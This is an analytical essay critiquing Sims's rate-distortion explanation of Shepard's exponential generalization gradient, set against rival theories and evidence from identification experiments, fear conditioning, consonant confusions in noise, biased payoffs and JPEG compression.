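A single confusion matrix isn't enough to determine s. Only the product of s and the loss enters the choice rule, so doubling every loss and halving s would leave all the response probabilities unchanged. The value of s is therefore meaningful only when the units of loss are fixed. If an experimenter knows that the loss is one unit per step and the observer transmits 0.32 bits, s must be −1. If two conditions share a loss function but differ in rate, the theory predicts how much steeper one gradient should be than the other. Earlier work had treated the steepness as a free parameter.

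### Nine identification experiments

Sims reanalysed nine published data sets in which people had to identify each stimulus with its own response. They cover four senses:

- **Taste:** the identification of different tastes.
- **Touch:** vibration patterns on the finger and forearm, and stiffness as judged by veterinarians.
- **Hearing:** Kornbrot's tones (from the neutral payoff condition), musical timbres, and spoken consonants in noise.
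- **Sight:** colours, two-dimensional shapes, and line lengths.

For each experiment, Sims estimated the losses for which an optimal channel would produce the observed confusions. He then plotted the observed values of G against these losses. In all nine experiments, the points lay close to an exponential curve.

He measures fit across the experiments with two root-mean-square errors. The error between the observed probability of each confusion and the probability given by the fitted channel is 0.011, or about one percentage point. The error between the observed values of G and the exponential curve is 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sims reports both to rule out the possibility that the exponential shape is an artifact of a badly fitting model.

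They do rule that out, but the second error is small mainly because the first one is, so the two numbers are not independent evidence. By the algebra above, any channel of this form has values of G that are exactly exponential in the averaged loss. If the fitted channel reproduces the confusions, G must therefore be nearly exponential too.

The first error is also small given the random variation in the data. D.P. heard each tone about 250 times, so chance alone gives a typical entry in that confusion matrix an error of about 0.02. This comparison is rough because the nine data sets vary in size, but a model that fits the observed numbers this closely may be flexible enough to fit their random variation too.

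### A loss for every confusion matrix

The more serious difficulty is that Sims inferred each loss function from the same confusions it was then used to explain. For eight tones, a confusion matrix has 56 free probabilities, seven for each tone. A loss function that is zero for correct answers also has 56 entries. If nothing restricts those entries, some loss function could probably be found to fit almost any confusion matrix.

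A theorem in information theory confirms this. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, asked when a communication system achieves the best possible trade-off. They started from the channel's behaviour and worked out which losses would make it optimal. As long as the responses carry some information, the channel is optimal if and only if the loss has the form

L(x, y) = −c · ln P(stimulus x | response y) + a(x)

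where c is any positive number and a(x) is any function of the stimulus alone. A response has a low loss when it is good evidence for the stimulus that was actually there. Gastpar and his co-authors did not present this result as new, and pointed out that a textbook had already set it as a problem.

We can check the formula by substituting it into the choice rule with s = −1/c. By Bayes' rule, P(stimulus x | response y) equals p(x) p(y|x) / q(y). Multiplying by q(y), as the choice rule requires, gives p(x) p(y|x). The factor p(x) and the term a(x) depend only on the stimulus, so they cancel when we normalize the probabilities, leaving the original channel, p(y|x).

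So any confusion matrix without zeros is optimal for some finite loss function. Zeros make little practical difference. D.P.'s table has five, for which the formula gives an infinite loss. But with only about 250 trials per tone, a zero may just mean that the mistake is rare, and Bayesian inference can assign it a large finite loss.

An observer with peculiar colour vision who sees the same four hues might be right 53% of the time, give each neighbouring hue 7% of the time and give the opposite hue 33% of the time. With s set to −1, the inferred loss is 2.02 for a neighbour and 0.47 for the opposite hue. G is 0.13 for neighbours and 0.62 for opposites, which is exactly exponential in those losses. A plot of G against inferred cost would therefore look as good for this observer as for one with ordinary vision. Only the inferred losses would look strange, because they would imply that confusing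 red with green hardly matters while confusing red with yellow is serious.

It can be hard to tell whether an inferred loss is sensible. In a draft of *To Code, Or Not To Code*, Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2001) worked out the loss for a signal and noise that both follow a double-exponential distribution, and got the absolute error plus a complicated correction. They commented that there was no straightforward answer to whether such a measure was practically meaningful, and that one would have to consider the system's physical objectives. An engineer usually knows those objectives beforehand and can check how close a code comes to meeting them. The 2003 paper suggests that evolution had the opportunity to match sources and channels in neural communication. That may well be true, but testing it requires some idea of what the organism needed that doesn't come from the errors it makes.

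### What happens when the method meets other observers

*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) applied Sims's method to people and 18 deep neural networks as they sorted degraded photographs into 16 categories. It inferred a separate loss function for each system and type of degradation. The fitted channels reproduced the confusions of every family of systems, with errors between 0.010 and 0.032. The error was 0.018 for humans and 0.014 for standard image-recognition networks.

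Caglar and her co-authors take this as evidence that people and networks follow a common principle of compression. The theorem suggests a less interesting explanation, that the method should fit nearly all systems if the loss can be chosen separately for each. Fits to a single exponential curve varied more, from an error of 0.004 for networks trained on many kinds of noise to 0.047 for vision transformers, with humans at 0.008. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how the systems make errors. But if an inferred loss reproduced a system's confusions exactly, G would be exactly exponential in its averaged loss, so departures from the curve partly measure how well the estimation worked.

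The estimation can work poorly even when the observer is optimal. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), the same three researchers simulated channels that were optimal for a known loss, drew confusions from them and tried to recover the loss. Of 1,800 runs, 138 broke down numerically. In 509 of the other 1,662, the symmetric part of the recovered loss had a correlation of 0.2 or less with the true one, failing even a lenient standard. Losses that pushed errors towards a few favoured answers were the hardest to recover. The researchers warn that a finite confusion matrix may not determine a unique loss, and they claim to recover only summary features of the rate–distortion curve.

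Inferred losses are therefore weak evidence of which errors matter to a perceptual system. The exponential plots show that the observed confusions are compatible with the theory, which was never much in doubt, but they can't show that the system is optimal.

### Fixing the loss or the rate in advance

The theory becomes testable when the loss is set independently of the observer's confusions, because a loss inferred from those confusions makes the observer optimal by construction. With an independent loss, an experimenter can calculate the best possible performance at each information rate and check whether a real observer falls short of it.

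*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind. Eleven people judged the roundness of ellipses, which came in twelve shapes and appeared for half a second among randomly moving dots. People could choose how precisely to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point on a scale of twelve narrow buttons, 0.8 on a scale of six wider ones and 0.6 on a scale of three. Wrong answers earned nothing. The researchers made the ellipses harder to see in some conditions and cut the response time from 5 seconds to 450 milliseconds in others. A simple computer program could identify every ellipse perfectly, so the limit lay in the people rather than the images.

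Because the payoffs were known, the same choice rule gave the best score for any given rate, and no loss had to be estimated. People adapted the precision of their answers to the conditions, as the theory predicts, but they didn't reach the maximum efficiency, and the researchers then looked for reasons. They couldn't have found that people were inefficient if they had been free to choose a loss that fit people's behaviour. The experiment supports the idea that people trade precision against capacity, but it doesn't directly test the exponential gradient.

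The loss may depend on more than points and money. In Kornbrot's neutral condition, every error carried the same penalty. If those payoffs alone determined the loss, G would be the same for every pair of tones, but D.P.'s values ranged from 0.74 to zero.

One can also restrict the loss without specifying it completely. One can require it to be a distance, though D.P.'s confusions already seem to rule that out, or require it to stay the same while the rate changes. Sims recognised that his account needed predictions to distinguish it from its competitors, and he tested three: how background noise changes the slope, whether unequal payoffs make the inferred loss unequal, and whether an image-compression program also has an exponential gradient.

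## Rival explanations of the exponential gradient

Sims needed such tests because several other theories predict an exponential gradient without assuming any limit on information. Some also describe a different behaviour, in which a person or animal can tell two things apart but still treats them alike.

### Guessing which things share a property

Sims begins his 2018 paper with a bird that eats a poisonous butterfly and afterwards avoids butterflies like it. Shepard had built his own explanation of the law around this kind of problem, in which the bird has to guess whether a slightly different butterfly is poisonous too. Shepard supposed that the poisonous butterflies fill a connected region of psychological space, which he called a consequential region. The bird knows that the region contains the butterfly it ate, but not how big the region is or where its edges lie.

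If the butterflies differ only in wing length, the region is an interval. Suppose the interval has length s, and the butterfly that the bird ate is equally likely to lie anywhere in it. Another butterfly at distance d then lies in the interval with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. The bird has to average over all the lengths it considers possible, weighted by its belief p(s):

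g(d) = ∫ p(s) (1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity

If a bird knew the length of the region, its gradient would fall in a straight line to zero. Uncertainty about the length makes the gradient curved, because only the longer regions include the more distant butterflies.

Suppose the bird starts out expecting short regions to be more common than long ones, with frequencies that fall off exponentially. A long region is more likely than a short one to include the butterfly that the bird happened to eat, in proportion to its length. After the meal, the bird's belief is therefore p(s) = s exp(−s/a)/a², where a is a constant, and the integral comes to exactly

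g(d) = exp(−d/a)

Other beliefs give other curves, but none of them gets steeper further out, because the second derivative of g is p(d)/d, which is never negative. The gradient therefore can't have the rounded top of a bell curve. Shepard's theory is easier to refute than Sims's formula, which does allow a bell curve.

Shepard considered only a single example. In 2001 the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths recast his theory as Bayesian inference over hypotheses about which things share a property. Their version handles several examples, and its hypotheses don't have to be regions of a space. Suppose the bird thinks that either 10 kinds of butterfly are poisonous or 40 kinds are, including the same 10, and considers both hypotheses equally likely. If it comes across poisonous butterflies at random, each of those 10 kinds has a 1 in 10 chance of turning up under the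 narrow hypothesis and 1 in 40 under the broad one. One example from the group of 10 raises the probability of the narrow hypothesis to 80%, and three raise it to 98%. The bird's avoidance becomes narrower, although the distances between butterflies haven't changed.

This preference for hypotheses that cover fewer things is called the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, devised a more direct test of it and found support across varied data sets. Sims's formula gives a single value of G for each pair of stimuli and has no term for the number of examples someone has seen.

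### Distance as the length of a program

Shepard's derivation assumes that stimuli are points in a psychological space, and it isn't obvious that a sentence or the plot of *Hamlet* is such a point. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, replaced spatial distance with a measure from the theory of computation, Kolmogorov complexity. K(b|a) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that turns a into b. A photograph and its negative are very close on this measure because a short program can swap black and white, even though they are as far apart as possible when compared pixel by pixel.

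The derivation squeezes each confusion probability between two bounds. One way to specify the response b to stimulus a is to write a program that describes all of a person's response probabilities, and then to add a code that picks out b. An efficient code needs about −log₂ p(b|a) bits for this. The shortest program can't be longer than that combination, so

K(b|a) ≤ K(p) − log₂ p(b|a)

where K(p) is the length of the program that describes the probabilities. In the other direction, nearly all the responses that a random process produces have no hidden pattern that would allow a shorter description, so K(b|a) is at least −log₂ p(b|a) for nearly all of them. Together the bounds make p(b|a) equal to 2 to the power −K(b|a), give or take a constant factor. Substituting this into Shepard's measure gives

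ln G(a, b) = −(ln 2 / 2) [ K(a|b) + K(b|a) ] + constant

G is therefore an exponential function of the length of the programs that turn each item into the other. The derivation assumes only that a computer could calculate the person's response probabilities.

The result is hard to apply to real data because its constant factor can be as large as 2 to the power K(p). In the table of D.P.'s answers to the eight tones, −log₂ p(b|a) runs from about 1 to 8 bits, leaving out the zeros. A program that reproduces the whole table would surely be much longer than 8 bits, so the uncertainty in the formula is greater than all the variation it would have to explain. The theorem describes the limit as items become indefinitely complex, and it applies to almost all pairs, not all. For example, people seldom mistake a photograph for its negative, though a short program converts one into the other. There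 is no general method for computing the length of the shortest program, so testing the law on complex pictures and language, as Chater and Vitányi suggest, would require a workable substitute for K.

### Invariance of the scale

Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that none of this machinery is necessary. In his view, any reasonable scale of perceived difference should carry the same information after someone adds a constant to it or multiplies it by one, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If f(x) is the strength of generalisation at a perceived difference x, he writes the condition for adding a constant α as

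f(x + α) = κ f(x)

where κ depends on α but not on x. For a very small α this becomes f′(x) = −λ f(x), whose solution is an exponential with slope λ. Multiplying the scale by a constant changes λ to match, and leaves the shape alone. Frank concludes that earlier explanations succeeded because they already contained this invariance, and that their talk of information or complexity was superfluous.

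The temperature analogy doesn't support such a strong condition. If someone's responses follow a bell curve in Celsius, they also follow one in Fahrenheit, with a different centre and width, so relabelling a scale doesn't force a curve to be exponential. Frank's equation requires a step of a given size to shrink the response by the same factor wherever on the scale it begins. This is the exponential law itself, as he proves. Perceived difference also has a natural zero, where the stimuli are identical, so its starting point is less obviously arbitrary than that of temperature.

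Rational inattention shows that a weaker and more plausible invariance isn't enough to produce the exponential choice rule. Under any information cost, adding a constant to every payoff in a state leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. But under some of the costs that Csaba constructs, the agent never makes certain errors, which can't happen under the exponential rule. Sims's derivation of the exponential therefore depends on Shannon's measure of information.

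Frank's approach does give a simple account of bell-shaped gradients. Suppose a perceived difference is the sum of contributions from several dimensions, and only the total matters. If each contribution is the square of a distance along its dimension, the total is the squared straight-line distance, and a gradient that is exponential in the total is bell-shaped in the distance. Frank wrote that he knew of no earlier explanation that unified the two shapes. Sims's formula from the same year also allows both. Frank's account suggests that stimuli that vary in several ways at once should give a bell curve, but D.P.'s gradient fell faster than an exponential even though the tones varied only in loudness. Loudness might depend on several hidden dimensions, but then it is hard to say in advance which stimuli should give which shape.

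### Bell-shaped gradients and other exceptions

Chater and Vitányi describe many other identification data sets with bell-shaped gradients like Nosofsky's. They note that this shape is central to a widely used family of models in which people categorise new things by comparing them with remembered examples.

They suggest that the bell shape appears when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart, and that the exponential law holds when they don't. They credit Daniel Ennis with a useful analysis of how perceptual noise could combine with an exponential law. A simple example shows how noise might round off the peak and leave the tail exponential. Suppose someone's response falls to 37% of its previous value with each unit of distance they perceive, but the distance they perceive is off by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Their average response then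 falls to 77% of its starting value over the first unit of true distance. Over the next three units, it falls to 50%, 40% and 37% of its value one unit earlier.

This would rescue Shepard's theory, since the consequential region would determine generalisation and noise would account for the rest. But it is hard to reconcile with the evidence for the law, much of which comes from identification errors. People make these errors largely because they can't tell the stimuli apart, which is the case where the exponential shape is supposed to break down.

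Confusions can also be asymmetric. Chater and Vitányi observe that people misremember complex shapes as simple ones, and unusual colours as more typical ones, more often than the reverse. Since a distance is the same in both directions, they attribute the asymmetry to details fading from memory and still assume symmetry. Sims's account allows asymmetric confusions, but it can predict which ones to expect only if the losses are known.

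### Generalising between photographs

Most tests of the law have used a small number of simple stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. In the study, 2,406 people in the United States judged, for example, how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another picture had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could rely on biological knowledge. Participants gave 390,819 judgements on a scale from 0 to 10, about nine for each pair of images. The researchers also analysed 214,200 earlier ratings of how similar the same images looked.

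They used Shepard's method to place the images in a four-dimensional space, and then compared four curves relating the judgements to distance. The table gives the share of the variation between pairs that each curve explained:

| Judgement | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared enzyme, animals | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Shared enzyme, fruits | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
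| Shared enzyme, vegetables | 20% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Similarity, animals | 85% | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| Similarity, fruits | 58% | 44% | 56% | 58% |
| Similarity, vegetables | 65% | 51% | 63% | 65% |

The exponential did about as well as a flexible curve with many more parameters. Much of the remaining variation in the enzyme judgements was noise, since two random halves of the data agreed only weakly for fruits and vegetables. Every quadratic curve also flattened with distance, as Shepard's theory requires.

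The evidence for that general shape is better than for the exponential in particular. On the enzyme question, which tested generalisation, the exponential beat a straight line by only about two percentage points and a quadratic by at most one. The fitted exponentials also levelled off well above zero, at 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables on a scale where 1 means identical. People apparently thought that even very different vegetables had a fair chance of sharing an enzyme. Marjieh and colleagues didn't fit a bell curve, and their data included few of the very similar pairs that would reveal a rounded peak.

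The participants could see both pictures and didn't need to identify either, so these gradients didn't come from people mistaking one animal for another.

### Mistaking one thing for another

The bird in Sims's example might avoid a harmless butterfly because it mistakes it for the poisonous kind, or it might see the difference and decide not to risk it. Either would produce a gradient, since similar butterflies are easier to confuse and also more likely to share a property. Chater and Vitányi point out that Shepard's theory and its Bayesian extension address why similar things tend to share properties, whereas the data Shepard collected are about confusion. They claim to explain only confusion, and regard the question about shared properties as much harder. Sims's original evidence is also limited to confusion, because all nine data sets he fitted came from identification tasks.

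Fear conditioning offers a way to separate the two. An experimenter pairs a stimulus with something unpleasant, then measures how far the fear spreads to similar stimuli. In *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization* (2019), Zaman, Struyf and colleagues gave 40 people a painful shock half the times a circle of a certain size appeared. They then showed circles of seven sizes, including the original. On each trial, people said whether the circle was the original and rated how much they expected a shock. The researchers also measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden burst of noise, an involuntary sign of fear.

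People mistook new circles for the original on 32% of trials, and recognised the original only 56% of the time. They expected a shock more, and blinked harder, when they judged a circle to be the original. But a gradient remained among the new circles they correctly judged to be different, and its shape did not differ detectably from the gradient for circles they took to be the original.

If fear came only from mistaken identity, people should have feared all the circles they recognised as new equally little. This test isn't quite conclusive, because people may answer "different" on anything from a hunch to complete certainty, and someone who is barely sure may still be a little afraid. Asking people whether the circle was the original also had an effect, as expectations of shock fell off less steeply in a separate group who were never asked.

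Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, went further by controlling how easily each person could tell the stimuli apart. The 140 participants saw flower-like shapes that ranged from round to spiky, and learned that a scream sometimes followed the middle shape. The researchers adjusted the spacing of the shapes for each person so that he or she noticed the difference between neighbours either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants then rated how likely a scream was to follow each of nine shapes, four times per shape, in six versions of the task.

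Individual ratings can separate the two explanations, though averages can't. Someone who fears a new shape only when they mistake it for the original should give it the original's rating on some trials and zero on others. Someone who transfers what they learned about the original to the new shape should give it an intermediate rating each time. A model based on misperception best fitted 15% of the 840 gradients, and a model based on transfer best fitted the rest. When the researchers tested the method on simulated data, it picked the right model about 85% of the time, so these shares are approximate.

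The 15% figure understates the role of confusion. More than half of the gradients (447) rose steadily towards the roundest or the spikiest shape instead of peaking, and the misperception model couldn't have produced them. It was the best-fitting model for about a third of the remaining 393. People also generalised more widely when the shapes were harder to tell apart.

The rising gradients are a problem for all the theories of the exponential, because people with these gradients expected more screaming from some new shapes than from the one they had heard scream. In Shepard's theory, a new stimulus can be at most as likely as the original to have the consequence. Distance from the original doesn't explain the ratings either, since shapes equally far away on opposite sides got very different ones. Afterwards, 76% of the people with rising gradients said they had worried about an even more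 dangerous flower, compared with 21% of those with peaked gradients. The first group seems to have inferred a rule, perhaps that spikier flowers scream more.

Other experiments give confusion a larger role. *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear* describes one that first measured how different two faces had to be for people to notice. After conditioning, people's expectation of shock spread to faces whose difference from the conditioned face was at or below that threshold, but not to faces above it. Yu, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2025), in *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior*, reanalysed experiments in which 80 people rated both the size of each circle and their expectation of a shock. They estimated what each person perceived from the size ratings alone, then used those estimates to explain the spread of fear. People differed widely in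 how they perceived the circles, and these differences affected how they generalised. Earlier theorists had inferred perceived similarity from the generalisation it was meant to explain, which is circular in much the same way as inferring a loss function from confusions.

### Compressing what one has learned

The rate–distortion account can answer the objection if the limited channel isn't in the senses. Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, the theory of how people and animals learn from reward. A basic reinforcement learner keeps a separate record for each stimulus, so it can't apply what it learns about one to another. Fang and Sims's learner tries to earn as much reward as possible, but also to use the simplest representations that let it do so.

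Suppose a bird meets four kinds of butterfly equally often, and two kinds are poisonous. Keeping track of the exact kind takes 2 bits, but knowing whether to eat it takes only 1. A bird that economises on information will put the two poisonous kinds in one class, even though its eyes can distinguish them. If both have orange wings, it may come to rely on wing colour and place a new orange butterfly in the same class. It will then avoid the new butterfly without mistaking it for a kind it already knows. Fang and Sims predict that learners will both merge stimuli into a few abstract states and rely on features that signal reward. They tested this in two experiments on how people generalise. Models with this principle of economy added matched human performance, but conventional models did not.

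There is independent evidence that learning itself has limited capacity. *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* cites an experiment by Anne Collins and Michael Frank in which people learned less well when they had more stimuli to learn about, even with the same amount of practice on each.

This reply broadens the theory, but it also moves the capacity limit from identifying stimuli to learning about them. A capacity estimated from how well someone identifies tones may be weak evidence of the capacity that limits what they learn about butterflies. Merging stimuli doesn't explain the rising gradients either, because a new flower merged with the original should get the same rating, not a higher one. And outperforming models that generalise poorly doesn't show that compression explains generalisation better than Shepard's inference does, because a bird reasoning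 about consequential regions would also avoid the new butterfly. Giving people more to learn at once could distinguish the two explanations. Compression should then make them generalise more broadly, while inference from the same examples and prior beliefs should leave the gradient unchanged.

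## Tests with noise, payoffs and image compression

Sims's three tests all concern confusion, where his account is strongest. His predictions about noise, unequal payoffs and image compression were all correct, so their value as evidence depends on whether his rivals predicted the same results.

### Consonants in noise

In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had five women take turns reading out syllables such as "pa", "ta" and "ma" while the other four wrote down which of 16 consonants they heard. The listeners had to guess if they weren't sure. They heard the speech through earphones, mixed with random noise at one of six signal-to-noise ratios, from 12 decibels, where the speech was well above the noise, to −18, where it was far below. Each ratio produced 4,000 answers. Perfect performance would have transmitted 4 bits per syllable,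 and the listeners' rate fell from 3.55 bits at the highest ratio to 0.06 at the lowest.

Sims assumes that noise lowers the listeners' information rate but leaves the loss function unchanged. The measured rate then determines how steep the gradient should be at each noise level, with no further parameters to adjust. He reports that the observed slopes closely matched these predictions.

Any sensible theory predicts that noise will flatten the gradient. In signal detection theory, if an observer is right 75% of the time on two equally common stimuli, doubling the width of the noise lowers accuracy to 63% and raises G from 0.33 to 0.58. In that task, all theories even predict the same exact relation between information and G. If the observer is equally accurate on both stimuli, G is the share of wrong answers divided by the share of right ones, and accuracy also determines the information.

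With more than two stimuli, the quantitative prediction does add something new. The observer in the earlier example of four hues on a ring transmits 0.95 bits. If noise hides the hue completely on 41% of trials and the observer guesses on those, the rate falls to 0.32 bits, and G becomes 0.30 for neighbouring hues and 0.20 for opposite ones. An optimal observer with the same rate and the same loss would have values of 0.37 and 0.14, so the guesser confuses opposite hues more often, and neighbouring hues less often, than is optimal.

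More generally, if the loss stays fixed, the logarithm of G is s times the cost of confusing the two stimuli. Noise changes s, so it should shrink the logarithm by the same factor for every pair, and the ratio between the logarithms for any two pairs should stay constant. One can check this in Miller and Nicely's tables. Here are two pairs, t with k and f with th (as in "thin"):

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct | Information (bits) | G for t and k | G for f and th | Ratio of the logarithms |
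|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 dB | 91% | 3.55 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| 6 dB | 83% | 3.23 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 0 dB | 72% | 2.80 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| −6 dB | 47% | 1.83 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −12 dB | 27% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| −18 dB | 8% | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

The ratio isn't constant. It falls from 3.2 to 0.9, which is too large a drop to put down to chance, although the ratios in the last two rows mean little because listeners could barely distinguish either pair. In light noise, listeners often confused f with th but almost never confused t with k. By −6 dB the two pairs were equally easy to confuse. A single line drawn through all the pairs can still have about the right slope at each noise level, even when individual pairs shift a long way relative to it.

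I picked these two pairs because they show the effect clearly, but Miller and Nicely found it across the whole set of consonants. They measured separately how much listeners learned about each feature of a consonant. Voicing is whether the vocal cords vibrate, which distinguishes b from p. Place is where in the mouth the speaker narrows the passage of air, which distinguishes p, t and k. At −6 dB, listeners received 81% of the available information about voicing but only 16% of that about place. One reason is that high-frequency sound helps to identify t, and the high frequencies of speech are weak, so noise covers them first.

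Miller and Nicely also filtered the speech, which gives a cleaner comparison. Listeners received 1.69 bits per consonant with only the frequencies from 200 to 400 hertz, and nearly the same rate, 1.58 bits, with only those from 2,000 to 5,000 hertz. The errors differed, though they should have looked much alike if the rate and a fixed loss determined the confusions. The low band carried 0.71 bits about voicing and 0.13 about place, while the high band carried 0.27 about voicing and 0.50 about place. Errors fell into consistent groups under the low filter but were scattered almost at random under the high one.

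Much of the information is probably lost to noise before it reaches the listener, which is easier to believe than that a noisy room makes mistaking t for k less serious. A channel that can be selective can drop the least valuable distinctions first, but noise in the earphones removes whatever it covers, regardless of value. Sims's account could accommodate this by applying the capacity limit to the damaged signal instead of the original consonant. The total information rate would then no longer be enough to predict the slope, since some of the loss would come from the noise and some from the listener.

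The exact numbers may not carry over to other speakers and listeners either. Lovitt and Allen, in *50 Years Late*, repeated part of the noise experiment in 2005 and found significantly different amounts of information for each feature. I think the noise test is still the best of the three, because it tests a numerical prediction that could have failed. It supports the claim that steepness follows the information rate on average, but the prediction's errors come from assuming a fixed loss.

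### Tones with unequal penalties

The second test compares Kornbrot's neutral payoffs with her biased ones, which penalised overestimates much more heavily than underestimates. Shepard's G combines both directions of confusion, so it can't show an asymmetry. Sims therefore looks for the asymmetry in the inferred loss.

To see how that works, set the loss for a correct answer to zero and rearrange the choice rule. The cost of answering y to stimulus x, measured in nats, is

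ln [ p(x|x) / q(x) ] − ln [ p(y|x) / q(y) ]

where q is the overall frequency of each response. An answer comes out as costly if the listener gives it to this stimulus less readily than to others. Applying the formula to Kornbrot's tables for the listener D.P., and averaging over the seven pairs of neighbouring tones, gives:

| Payoff condition | Answering one key too high | Answering one key too low |
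|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Biased | 0.70 | −0.13 |

The losses are equal when the penalties are equal and very unequal when they aren't. Sims found the same pattern using Bayesian estimates instead of this direct calculation. In a formal comparison, his model with an asymmetric loss also did better than one based on symmetric perceptual distance.

But symmetric distance on its own is a weak opponent. Thurstone's model, in which a listener only moves the boundaries between the keys, already fits these data well. So does a model with symmetric similarity, provided that it also has a free bias towards each key. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, refitted Kornbrot's data with two versions of that model. In one, similarity fell exponentially with distance, and in the other it followed a bell curve. The table gives the chi-square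 statistic, a measure of misfit that should be close to the number of degrees of freedom if a model is right:

| Model | Neutral, D.P. | Neutral, D.J. | Biased, D.P. | Biased, D.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone (logistic noise) | 36.7 | 29.1 | 21.9 | 19.6 |
| Bell-shaped similarity plus bias | 35.0 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 13.1 |
| Exponential similarity plus bias | 56.9 | 52.6 | 289.0 | 245.5 |
| Degrees of freedom | 30 | 21 | 23 | 20 |

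Nosofsky's bell-shaped model has no asymmetric loss, but it accounts for the biased condition about as well as Thurstone's does. It explains the whole lean in responses by a separate bias towards each key. For D.P., the biases towards the eight keys all lay between 0.44 and 0.72 in the neutral condition, but ranged from 3.87 for key 1 down to 0.07 for key 8 in the biased condition.

There is a simple reason why one model finds a bias where another finds a loss. Write b(y) for the bias towards a key and d(x, y) for a symmetric measure of dissimilarity. Then

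b(y) exp[ −d(x, y) ] = q(y) exp{ −[ d(x, y) − ln( b(y)/q(y) ) ] }

The left side is Nosofsky's model and the right side is Sims's, with the expression in square brackets as the loss. D.P. pressed key 1 about five times as often as key 8, but the fitted bias towards key 1 was 53 times the bias towards key 8. Sims's model ties the bias towards a key to how often it is pressed, so it can only account for the difference with an asymmetric loss. The two sides give identical response probabilities, so the experiment can't show which description is right.

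Comparing the inferred losses with the actual payoffs is a harder test, and D.P.'s results fail it. In the biased condition, an underestimate scored 11 points less than a correct answer, but the inferred loss for answering one key too low is slightly negative (−0.13 nats), as if it were better than the correct answer. Adding a perceptual distance to the points makes the mismatch worse. Overestimates lost 8 points more than underestimates, and the inferred losses differ by 0.83 nats, or about 0.1 nats per point. The loss for an underestimate should then be at least 1.1 nats, plus whatever the distance adds. The distance between neighbouring tones would have to be negative to bring this down to −0.13.

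Signal detection theory can explain this more easily. Pressing key 5 was risky if the tone might be softer, so a listener trying to earn points would press it only after a fairly loud impression, which was more likely to come from tone 6. D.P. did this in the biased condition, pressing key 5 for tone 6 on 120 trials and for tone 5 on only 92. The theory therefore explains how payoffs that favour right answers could lead someone to give wrong ones, though these counts don't prove that D.P. placed the boundaries in the best positions.

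A change of boundaries alone doesn't explain Nosofsky's fits, in which the distance between the softest and loudest tones was 25% greater for D.P. under the biased payoffs and 18% greater for D.J. The larger penalties may have made the listeners pay closer attention, or the listeners may have had more practice. Two listeners and one change of payoffs aren't enough to tell which.

### An image-compression program

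If the exponential gradient comes from efficient communication, it should also appear in systems without minds. For the third test, Sims looked for it in JPEG, a common format for compressing photographs. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the finest ones, because people are less likely to notice errors there. The rounding introduces small errors, so a pixel often has a different brightness after compression.

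Sims compressed greyscale photographs of natural scenes with JPEG and counted how often each input brightness produced each output brightness, which gave him a confusion matrix for pixels. He could read the loss from the JPEG algorithm instead of inferring it from the matrix. This loss is close to the squared error in the amounts of the wave patterns that make up the image, with coarse patterns weighted more heavily. G fell exponentially as the average loss increased.

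This test avoids the circularity of fitting a loss function to the errors it has to explain. It is also evidence against the view that exponential gradients arise only from inference. JPEG compression makes no inference about which pixels share a property or where a consequential region lies, so Shepard's theory can't explain its gradient.

Other rival accounts are easier to reconcile with the JPEG finding. Chater and Vitányi's theorem covers any process that a computer can calculate, including JPEG, although it is too imprecise to predict the plot. Frank argues from the invariance of scales, without referring to minds. Sims's remark that the finding is hard to reconcile with alternative explanations is therefore true of Shepard's explanation and its Bayesian extension, but too strong as a general claim.

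The result also doesn't confirm Shepard's law in its original form, because squared error isn't a distance. It violates the triangle inequality, since two one-unit steps have a total squared error of 2, while a single two-unit step has a squared error of 4. JPEG's gradient, like the earlier one for line lengths, fits only Sims's broader law.

Efficiency may not be the cause of the exponential gradient even in image compression. The error in a pixel is the sum of the rounding errors in many wave patterns. Sums of many small, roughly independent errors tend to follow a normal curve, and if the curve has the same width at every brightness, G is exponential in squared error. A wasteful program that added normal noise to each pixel would have such a gradient too. One could test whether efficiency matters by running the same analysis on programs that have the same average error but use very different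 amounts of data. If the wasteful ones also produced exponential gradients, the gradient would be a poor sign of efficient coding.

The JPEG result shows that a system can have an exponential gradient without doing inference, but human perception might still produce one through inference. We learn less from finding another exponential gradient as more kinds of system turn out to have them.

### People and machine vision

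Caglar and colleagues also look beyond the exponential shape for differences between people and the 18 neural networks they studied. They used about 168,000 human judgements of photographs with 12 kinds of degradation, such as blur, low contrast and random noise, most at several strengths.

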